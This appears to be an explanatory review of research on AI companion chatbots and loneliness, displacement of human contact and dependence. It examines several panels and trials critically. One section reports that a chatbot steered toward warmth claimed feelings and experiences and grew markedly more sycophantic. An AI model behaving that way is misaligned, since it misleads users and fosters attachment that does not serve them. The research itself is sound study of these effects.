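Users who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being than others who used the site equally intensely, with a coefficient of −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The well-being score combines loneliness with things like life satisfaction and a sense of belonging. Because unhappy people might describe their relationships with chatbots differently, the researchers also used chat records to measure the share of each person's sessions that involved companionship. With this measure, the coefficient was closer to zero, at −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09), but still clearly negative, so differences in how people describe themselves can't explain the whole link.

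Other results depended more on how the researchers measured companionship. When they used people's stated main purpose, companionship was associated with especially low well-being among those who used the site intensely or disclosed a lot to their chatbots. When they used people's descriptions of their chatbots instead, neither pattern was significant. The people who donated their chats also weren't typical of all users. They disclosed more and had lower well-being than those who declined, according to the supplement to the published article, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). The researchers corrected for this statistically, but could only account for the differences they measured.

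The researchers also found emotional distress in 61% of the conversations in which users disclosed a lot about themselves, and suicidal thoughts in 18%. Some users wrote about childhood trauma or long-standing mental illness, which must have begun before they used the chatbot. This supports the idea that people in trouble seek out companions, but it doesn't show whether the companions then helped or made things worse. Zhang and colleagues accept two possible explanations for their main result. Heavy reliance on chatbots may build a habit of avoiding people, or people who already feel bad may both want companionship and use the chatbot more.

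The researchers also tested whether using AI for companionship makes up for a lack of friends. Users with smaller social networks had lower well-being, and companionship use had no detectable effect on this gap. In the study's estimates, more intense use went with higher well-being at every typical network size, and the link was stronger for people with small networks (about 0.36 for those one standard deviation below the average size, against 0.14 for those one standard deviation above). These estimates appear to contradict the Stanford HAI article, which says that intense use went with poor well-being among people with few ties.

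Other surveys have produced different results. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was largest among people with the weakest human ties. Among the users, however, those who depended more on the AI emotionally were lonelier. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use did. Older people in Guangzhou may respond differently from Character.AI users, or the lonelier ones may be less likely to try AI. A single survey can't separate these possibilities, even if it includes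 chat records.

### Why relief and greater loneliness can both be true

Folk and Dunn's result is compatible with De Freitas's because the studies measured different things. De Freitas and his co-authors asked people how lonely they felt just after a chat, while Folk and Dunn asked how isolated they had felt over four months, most of which they had not spent chatting. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but can't replace proper meals.

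Folk's explanation is that chats displace more rewarding conversations with people. The UBC trial supports the idea that human conversation is more rewarding, since texting a person reduced loneliness more than texting Sam, but it doesn't show that anyone gave up a human conversation to talk to Sam. Chatbots also sometimes lead to human conversations. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment from Dunn's group, in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something irrelevant.

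Chatbots may also comfort people for an evening without changing their long-term loneliness. On this account, greater use preceded greater isolation in Folk and Dunn's study because people whose lives were already becoming lonelier turned to chatbots early on. The two- and three-week trials, neither of which found that a chatbot changed loneliness, fit this explanation well, as does the result for social connection. But those trials were short, and participants used assigned chatbots for a few minutes a day. Someone who chooses a companion and spends every evening with it could lose much more human contact.

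A year-long randomised trial could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would recruit lonely adults who did not yet use a companion and offer a randomly chosen half of them a free subscription. Another group could receive a human texting partner, as in the UBC trial. The researchers would ask about loneliness at random moments, so that they did not measure it only just after a chat, and would record how much time people spent with others and how much they wanted to. They would then compare everyone offered a subscription, including those who never used it, with everyone who was not, because comparing only the enthusiastic users would reintroduce self-selection.

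If the displacement explanation is right, people with the subscription should first see less of others and then become lonelier than the control group. If chatbots only comfort people briefly, the two groups should be equally lonely at the end of the year, though the heaviest users might still be the loneliest participants.

Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the offer raised loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. It would need about 6,300 in each group if so few people accepted the subscription that the average effect was half as big. The closest existing studies each lack part of this design. The year-long Character.AI panel by Zhang and colleagues measured contact with other people but assigned nobody to a companion, and the ChatGPT deactivation experiment used random assignment but lasted only weeks.

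## Whether companion use replaces time with other people

Folk suspects that some chatbot users become more isolated because chats displace better conversations with people. Chatbots can do this by taking up time, but also by answering questions that people would otherwise ask someone else. Even a twenty-second chat can displace a conversation, if someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning their mother.

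### What happened with earlier technologies

Psychologists once had the same worry about the internet. Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998), in *Internet paradox*, followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online, and reported that internet use reduced their social involvement and well-being. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), a three-year follow-up with 208 people, found that the harm had faded. In a newer sample of 406 people who had just bought a computer or a television, internet use generally had good social effects, but extraverts and people with plenty of support gained the most, while introverts and people with little support did worse.

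Hall and Liu (2022), in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*, found very little causal evidence that social media had replaced face-to-face time, and concluded that it most likely replaces other media. Face-to-face time has fallen in the United States, Britain and Australia, but the decline began well before social media, according to the University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says* (2022). Someone who sees less of people after a year with an AI companion may therefore be following a general trend, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether the companion contributed.

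An experiment on Facebook gives displacement more support. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The users socialised more with family and friends but also watched more television alone, so only part of the time they gained went to other people.

### A year with Character.AI

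Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users in 2024 and 2025 and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the others had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. About half of the original group had already used Character.AI for more than a year, so the study provides little evidence about how people begin using it.

Both surveys measured interaction intensity, which combined time spent chatting with how much chatbots had become part of a person's routine, including whether the person would be sorry to lose them. They also measured companionship use, which meant relating to chatbots as company, and self-disclosure, which meant how readily people told chatbots personal things.

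Compared with otherwise similar users, those who began one standard deviation higher on intensity were 0.43 standard deviations higher on intensity a year later, 0.32 higher on companionship use and 0.28 higher on self-disclosure. People who chatted a lot, for whatever reason, were therefore more likely than others to later treat chatbots as company and confide in them.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the three kinds of engagement reinforce one another, but their evidence is mixed. People who named companionship as their main purpose at the start chatted more intensely a year later (coefficient 0.40). When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, the coefficient fell to 0.03 and was no longer significant. Early self-disclosure did not predict later intensity or companionship use.

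These coefficients compare users with one another, so they do not show that use grew. The average answer to every question about intensity was lower in the second survey, although the two averages come from different sets of people. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the app, but among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots as some form of company rose from 173 to 217.

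The evidence for displacement comes from a question about how much time per day people had spent with others in person during the past week. The six possible answers ran from less than 10 minutes to more than three hours. Users with higher intensity reported less time with people, with a coefficient of −0.17, and the figures for companionship use (−0.14) and self-disclosure (−0.15) were similar. To estimate how much this mattered for well-being, the researchers used two equations, which in simplified form are:

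time with people at follow-up = d × chatbot use at follow-up + controls + error

well-being at follow-up = b × time with people at follow-up + c × chatbot use at follow-up + earlier well-being and chatbot use + controls + error

Multiplying the link between chatbot use and human contact (d) by the link between human contact and well-being (b) gives the indirect effect, the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that human contact accounts for. For intensity, it is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02, and it is also −0.02 for the other two measures. The indirect effect for intensity amounts to a difference of a few hundredths of a point on the seven-point well-being scale between users one standard deviation apart.

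According to the paper's abstract, lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but the estimates don't support that. For intensity, the direct link was −0.06, more than twice the indirect link through in-person contact. The direct link was not significant (interval −0.13 to 0.01), but taken at face value, the estimates imply that in-person contact explains a little over a quarter of the total. Among the 331 people who still used the app, the direct link was −0.11 and significant, while the indirect link was still −0.02, so in-person contact explains only about a sixth of the total.

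A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether heavy users had lost contact with people during the year or had seen little of them all along. Suppose Ruth starts working from home. She loses several hours a day with colleagues, which counts as time with people in the survey, and starts chatting with her companion at lunch because nobody else is there. In the data, she would look like someone whose chatbot had displaced human contact. The researchers controlled for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots, but those controls would not account for a switch to working from home.

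People with few friends may also turn to companions. In the group's earlier survey, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, users with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more to them, but they did not use chatbots more intensely overall. Having few friends is therefore a better explanation for the panel's results on companionship and self-disclosure than for its result on intensity.

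The researchers checked whether their results depended on measuring chatbot use so late. They simulated each person's use at points during the year by mixing the scores from the two surveys. The link between use and later well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This pattern would be expected if chatbots affect people within weeks, but something that happened shortly before the second survey, such as Ruth's office closing, would also produce it. The simulation also cannot replace the missing information about how much people saw others at the start.

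The 108 people who quit raise a similar question about cause and effect, because some users stop when their social lives improve. One teenager quoted in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) wrote that the urge to use Character.AI faded "once I started spending more time with my friends". Zhang and colleagues scored everyone who had quit as zero for chatbot use. If many had quit because they were seeing more of their friends, low chatbot use would be linked to more time with people because friends had displaced the chatbot. Leaving out the quitters barely changed the link between intensity and time with people (−0.16), and weakened the links for companionship use and self-disclosure to −0.11. The quitters therefore cannot account for most of the pattern, though friends could also have reduced chatbot use among those who stayed.

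Some users say their companion led them towards other people. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) interviewed a 40-year-old woman who had struggled for years to leave her home because of a visible disability. She credited Replika with helping her overcome her withdrawal, but also described a traumatic role-play with it that had lasting effects on her mental health.

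### Two weeks without ChatGPT

An experiment can avoid the problem of timing by taking the chatbot away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, by Dora Zhao and colleagues, did this with ChatGPT, with 306 people in the two-week group and 319 in the one-day group. Zhao, who also worked on the Character.AI panel, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many earlier experiments had examined what happens when people start using AI, but assistants had since become so common that her team wanted to study the effects of sustained use.

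A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Everyone answered short daily surveys about their mood, work and the people they had seen, and longer surveys before, during and after the two weeks. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference during the two weeks | Statistically significant? |
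|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | Yes |
| Number of people met (daily reports) | 0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising (daily reports) | 0.13 | No |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.14 | No |
| Time spent working (daily reports) | −0.05 | No |

The effect on loneliness was small, equivalent to about 54% of the two-week group being less lonely than the average person in the other group. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

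The difference between the groups in time spent socialising grew by about 0.024 standard deviations a day, or roughly a third of a standard deviation over the two weeks. This growth was significant, but the average difference over the whole period was not, so the abstract's statement that people spent more time socialising is true only in a limited sense. The difference in the number of people met also widened. A gradual increase makes sense because it takes time to arrange to see people, and it suggests that a longer break might have had a larger effect.

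As Dolan notes, the researchers planned their sample to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times the difference they found for loneliness. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. The researchers also departed from their preregistered main analysis, but the original method gave estimates of similar size and in the same direction, so the change is unlikely to have created the result.

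Among people who completed the final survey of the two-week period, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had gone without AI for as long as they were supposed to. The true figures may be lower, since the researchers would not have known about someone using another company's assistant on a phone unless that person admitted it. Breaking the rules probably made the measured effect smaller, because it made the two groups more alike.

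Unequal dropout could have biased the result in either direction. The researchers gave the control group a one-day break partly to keep dropout similar, but 26% of that group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The bonuses may explain the difference, since participants earned $80 for a full two-week break and $5.71 for a one-day break. If mostly people with busy social lives left the control group, those who stayed would look lonelier, and the break would seem more helpful than it was. Weighting the results to correct for dropout gave similar estimates, but weighting corrects only for differences the researchers measured. OpenAI funded the participants' payments but had no role in the design or analysis.

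### Why longer-standing users changed more

The break reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but how much time people normally spent on it each day made no detectable difference. This is surprising if ChatGPT displaces contact with other people mainly by taking up time, because the heaviest users had the most time to regain.

The result makes more sense if ChatGPT mainly replaces asking other people for help. Someone who has used it for three years may have stopped asking her brother about the car and her neighbour about the garden, even though asking ChatGPT takes her only five minutes a day. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over time. But people chose when to open their accounts, and those who did so early may differ in other ways, such as their jobs. The result also differs from the early internet studies, in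 which the harm faded as users gained experience.

### What lasted after people could use AI again

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had taken the long break were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. About 71% of the original participants answered the follow-up survey.

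They also reported spending less time on AI than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations, which would be a substantial change if those reports were accurate. But among the 326 people who shared their usage records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes on ChatGPT. The long-break group spent about 68 fewer minutes on it over two weeks than before the experiment, but this estimate was very uncertain.

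The records covered fewer people and only ChatGPT, so they may have missed a real reduction. People who had just gone two weeks without AI may also have come to think of themselves as light users, however much they actually used it. Allcott and colleagues found a large and lasting drop in use in the Facebook experiment. That makes a change of habit plausible here too, but the ChatGPT records do not confirm one.

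If people really had gone back to their old level of use, it is harder to explain why they were still less lonely. They may have kept up contacts they renewed during the break. For example, Ruth might keep having lunch with a colleague she first approached about a spreadsheet, even after she could ask ChatGPT again. But the follow-up did not measure how much people socialised, so it cannot show whether this happened.

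### Asking a chatbot instead of a person

When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% mixed or worse interactions. In 19% of the answers, people said they had sought out more contact. Only 8% explicitly mentioned asking a person for something they would usually have asked AI for, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. Others mentioned having more free time or being more attentive in conversation, so asking people instead of AI is one of several possible reasons for the change.

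The researchers also tested whether socialising explained the drop in loneliness. People who spent more time socialising one week into the break, or were more satisfied with their socialising, tended to be less lonely at the end. This is better evidence than the Character.AI panel could provide because the socialising came before the outcome. It is still not conclusive, since the experiment randomly assigned the break, not the socialising. Someone whose friend happened to visit that week would have had more company and felt less lonely with or without ChatGPT.

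*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about requests for help. In the study, 248 office workers imagined doing various tasks with or without AI, then rated how likely they would be to seek a colleague's help on a five-point scale. Ratings were 0.24 points lower on average with AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points) and also significant for having work checked (0.26), but not for looking up facts or seeking reassurance about a piece of work. One participant said they would still value a colleague's help but would "need it less".

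Workers were more willing to ask colleagues for help when they imagined using the AI in a workspace their colleagues could see. Some said that colleagues would then already know the background and could see that they had tried to solve the problem. This suggests that an assistant's design can affect how much it replaces asking colleagues for help. But the participants were reporting what they would do in imagined situations, which may not match what they would do in real ones.

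Students describe something similar in real classrooms. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), some said that when they asked classmates for help, they received ChatGPT's output or a suggestion to ask ChatGPT themselves. Displacement can therefore affect people who don't use AI, because the people they would ask for help use it. An experiment that takes ChatGPT away from one person at a time cannot undo this, since everyone around that person still has it. The effect on human contact might be larger if a whole office or class gave up AI together.

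These results are only indirect evidence about companions. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversation topics in the deactivation experiment, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially. A person who loses a work assistant may have to ask someone else for help, but a person who loses a companion may be losing the one they confide in. Some users might call a friend instead, while others might have nobody to call or be too upset to try.

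### What an experiment with companion users would need to measure

A deactivation experiment on companion users would need to measure the loss of the companion separately from any gain in human contact. After Replika altered its companions without warning in 2023, the share of posts about mental health on a forum for its users rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to a Harvard working paper cited in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). In a two-week experiment, such distress could outweigh or temporarily hide the benefit of seeing more people. Researchers would therefore need to ask participants daily about missing the companion as well as about loneliness, and the break would probably need to last a month or more. They would also need to screen out people who might be at risk without their companion, which would limit what the experiment could show about the most dependent users.

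The Character.AI panel shows why researchers should measure people's human contact before they take a break from their companions. Researchers should also include phone calls and messages, because a companion might replace a weekly call to a sister. And they would need to know how people used the time they gained, since someone who switches from Replika to another chatbot, or to television, doesn't gain any human company.

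Researchers could study this with the questions about wanting company from Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial if they also asked whom people wanted company from. After a companion is gone, a user might want to see friends more, or might just want the companion back. Guingrich and Graziano also waited until the end of their trial to ask permission to collect people's chats, because people may talk differently if they know someone will read their conversations. Chats collected this way could show whether someone had used the companion to avoid a friend or to prepare for a difficult talk with that friend.

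A fixed payment to stop using a companion may fail to recruit the most attached users. Researchers could instead ask each person how much they would need to be paid to stop, and offer more to those who ask for more. They could also pay both groups equally for completing surveys, so that fewer people have a reason to leave the control group.

An experiment in which users take a break from their companions could test the displacement view against the secure-base view. If companions displace people, users should see more of others during the break, once the initial distress has passed. If companions give users the confidence to go out, they should see less of others. Both effects could occur in different users and cancel out in the average. To detect this, researchers would have to ask users before the break whether they turned to the companion instead of friends or for encouragement to see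 friends, and predict a different result for each group.

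## Whether users come to depend on a companion

Dependence here means continued wanting or reliance that a person finds hard to give up, whether or not using the companion still brings pleasure or benefit. Heavy use alone doesn't show dependence, because some heavy users could stop without regret.

### How liking and wanting come apart

People usually want what they like, but psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again, because one can change without the other. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge based a theory of drug addiction on this distinction. They proposed that repeated use makes the brain react more and more strongly to reminders of the drug, so the craving grows even if the drug gives less pleasure than before.

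Something similar could happen to Ruth, who in March looks forward to her evening chats and enjoys them. By October the replies have become predictable and often bore her, yet she opens the app as soon as she gets home and feels restless when the service is down. A researcher who asked only whether she enjoyed the chats might conclude that she was becoming less dependent on the chatbot, while one who counted only her hours might conclude that she loved it.

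In gambling and drug use, wanting without liking can lead people to lose their health or livelihood. Kirk and colleagues describe a milder and more common form, in which people spend time on something they no longer enjoy much and lose sleep, exercise or company as a result. Their trial, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a relationship-seeking chatbot makes this pattern more likely.

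### A dial for warmth

To find the steering vector that makes their model warmer or colder, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples in which two answers followed the same message, one warm and personal, the other formal and distant. They then searched for the vector, v, that favoured the warm answers when they added it and the distant ones when they subtracted it. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength:

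steered activity = original activity + λ × v

The trial used five settings of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with about 400 people at each. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Towards the warm end, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and told users more and more about itself.

The researchers steered the model rather than simply instructing it to be friendly because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. They simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation. Models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that each increase in steering made the answers feel warmer and that the answers still made sense.

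Turning up the dial also made the model flatter people more. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, settings slightly beyond those in the trial. People who grew attached to the warm versions may therefore have done so partly because the chatbot agreed with them.

### What changed over four weeks

After each weekday chat, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. At the first session, they rated the warm versions (the two positive settings) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so boredom with the warm chatbots explains slightly less than half of the change, and the rest came from people growing to like the cold ones.

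Attachment changed differently over time. To measure separation distress, the researchers asked participants every Friday how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points out of 100.

| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
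| Sadness when the chats ended | 6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Relying on the AI for problems and advice | 2.7 | Grew most among people assigned emotional topics |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 | Settled after the first week |
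| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier intentions |

These randomised comparisons are good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become. The evidence that people came to want the chatbot more over time is weaker. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when "finished this week" meant losing daily access to the chatbot rather than taking a break until Monday, as it had in earlier weeks. Someone equally attached throughout could easily have given a higher answer that week, so the jump shows that people minded losing the chatbot but not that they had wanted it more each week.

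The researchers also gave participants a chance to act on their feelings. They announced that they would shut down the servers, then let people choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned people nothing. Still, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness about the chats ending than those who left at once (66 points against 36).

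Some of the goodbyes were probably politeness. The odds of saying goodbye (the chance that someone does it divided by the chance that they don't) were about twice as high after a month of chats as after a single one, which implies that roughly 28% of people who chatted only once said goodbye. People were not randomly assigned to the studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. The warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of those people felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

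The difference in future intentions is harder to explain by politeness or by the ending. People who had used the warm versions were 5.8 points more interested in AI companionship afterwards (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5), and those who had discussed emotional matters instead of politics were 7.5 points more interested. A single chat had no detectable effect on intentions a month later. Using a companion may therefore create some of the later demand for companions, which complicates the claim that users simply consent to what they get. But people stated these intentions at the end of a paid study, and the researchers did not check whether they acted on them.

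Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderately warm setting, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest setting put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about as high on relationship-seeking as the steered model would at λ = 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to neutral. Letting the chatbot remember earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes. Among people whose chatbot lacked this memory, warm versions were still rated as remembering more than cold ones.

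### One more person in 23

Kirk and colleagues looked for people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. They fitted one line to each participant's ratings of the chatbot and another to their weekly sadness, then sorted people by whether each line sloped up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23.0% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. This doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of users became dependent, because the basic classification used only the direction of each line. Someone who liked the chatbot slightly less and missed it slightly more would be included. The jump in sadness in the last week also tilted many people's lines upwards.

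If changes in liking and wanting had been unrelated, about 28% of participants would have been in the dependency group (the 68.2% whose wanting rose multiplied by the 41.1% whose liking fell). The actual share was lower, so for most people liking and wanting still moved together. The classification can miss dependence. Someone who enjoyed the chats more each week and could no longer do without them would be in the 45.2% whose pattern the researchers call "aligned engagement".

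Comparing the share at different settings is more informative, because everyone faced the same last week and the same method of sorting. The researchers report the comparison as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm version showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one.

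The estimate is imprecise. Judging from the reported test, a 95% interval for the difference would run from almost nothing to nearly 9 percentage points. The difference was clearer between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, which is closest to how people use companions, and people who discussed politics with a cold one. The number needed to harm for that comparison was 11, a difference of about 9 points (roughly 27% against 18%). "Harm" is a strong word in both cases, since the outcome is a pattern of answers and the researchers did not check whether it damaged anyone's life.

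### No gain in health to explain the attachment

Many friendships also become less exciting and more important with time. Growing attachment would be less worrying if people got something lasting from it, so the researchers measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. They combined these measures into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

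The warm versions improved neither emotional nor social health. For emotional health, the difference from the cold versions was zero (interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), so any average benefit or harm was probably small. For social health, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version than a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this difference shrank over the month.

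Talking about feelings did not help either. After a month, participants who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who argued about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had chatted only once, and the political group was slightly better off. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct damage but replaced something more useful. Again, though, the study did not randomly assign people to chat once or for a month.

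These results compare one kind of chatbot with another, so they don't contradict the evidence that a chat can relieve loneliness for an evening. They do weaken one defence of attachment to warm chatbots, which is that people come back because the warmth is good for them. Participants were paid to come back for short chats on a fixed schedule, so the trial could not show whether anyone would have stayed up late chatting, or tried to stop and failed.

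### ChatGPT users who chose to chat for longer

In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, so participants had some control over how much they used it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, to talk to a neutral voice or to talk to a more expressive one. They also assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, a personal question such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one such as how history had shaped technology. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

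Neither assignment had a significant effect on emotional dependence (which covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it), compulsive use, loneliness or contact with other people. People who chose to chat for longer did worse on all four measures. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but one averaged almost 28.

As with loneliness, longer chats may make people more dependent, or more dependent people may chat for longer. The researchers adjusted for how dependent people were at the start, but they first measured this after a week of chatting, so they could have missed dependence that formed within days. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

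*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in the same trial who used voice did better than people who typed, once time spent chatting was taken into account. That adjustment can mislead because the expressive voice led people to chat for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for typing. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes therefore matches typical voice users with unusually keen typists. If keen users are more prone to dependence, voice will look safer than it is. The revised abstract by Fang and colleagues reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

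Warmth increased attachment in the British trial, while an expressive voice had no clear effect on dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Differences in how the trials were designed may explain this. The British researchers compared warm chatbots with deliberately cold ones, while every version in the MIT and OpenAI trial came from the same fairly friendly model. The questionnaires also differed, and fewer people are likely to feel that they need ChatGPT than to feel a little sad that a conversation is over. After a week, the average dependence score in the MIT and OpenAI trial was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so small differences between the groups would have been hard to detect.

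People who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it as a friend, scored higher on dependence at the end of the study, as did people who had used companion apps such as Character.AI before. These links could help identify users at risk, but the researchers asked about trust and friendship only at the end, so dependence could already have shaped the answers.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use by having an AI model label more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness or possible dependence, so that no human had to read them. They then compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, who had each been among its top 1,000 users on at least one day, with a random sample of voice users. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

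In a survey of 4,076 people from the two groups, the heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group called it a friend. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. Voice mode at first worked only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the people it was meant to study.

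Trials of this size are unlikely to detect dependence if it is concentrated in a few people. If one user in a hundred became dependent within a month, the trial with 981 people would have included about ten of them, or roughly one in each group.

A smaller study by Microsoft found much larger changes in how attached people felt. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations for five weeks, while another 60 used the internet and AI as usual. In the encouraged group, perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points and perceived empathy from AI by 26, and people felt more comfortable asking AI for personal help. But participants asked to confide in a chatbot for five weeks may have reported attachment because they thought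 the researchers expected it. Chandra and colleagues call the study exploratory.

### Teenagers

Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and the average age in the MIT and OpenAI trial was 40, so neither study provides much evidence about teenagers. De Freitas cites a spring 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. A third had discussed something important or serious with an AI instead of a person. De Freitas thinks adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control.

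Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected what young people write about their own use of AI companions. They searched 895,600 Reddit posts from 260 communities for words related to attachment, distress and overuse, then used an AI model to pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. They sorted the resulting 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts, into 53 topics.

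The posters described comfort, a place to try out identities and a chance to rehearse conversations. They also described companions taking the place of friends, trouble at school and distress when they tried to leave. They felt guilt or obligation towards the companion even though they knew it was artificial, which casts doubt on how much a label such as "this is an AI" can protect users.

The posts cannot show how common any of this is, because the search favoured posts about dependence and people who lose interest in an app rarely write to a forum about it. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was correct about 95% of the time when it labelled a writer as a teenager, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers, perhaps those with fewer references to school or parents.

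Surveys can include people who don't post on forums. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of Danish high-school students, in which those who talked to chatbots as they would to a friend were lonelier and felt less supported than students who did not use chatbots. But loneliness is not dependence, and the comparison can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

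### Attachment and addiction

Some researchers call what these users describe an addiction. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on research led by Karen Shen, a doctoral student there. She compares chatbots to a genie that grants almost any request instantly and with little effort. Her team analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 online discussion boards, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Many of the writers said the chatbot dominated their thoughts and crowded out other activities, and some had tried to quit and failed.

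Psychiatrists recognise some addictions that involve no drug. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* explains that the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, includes both gambling and gaming disorders. Neither includes chatbot addiction as an official diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* lists features that would count towards such a diagnosis, including preoccupation, loss of control, withdrawal, continued use despite harm, and tolerance (needing more to get the same effect).

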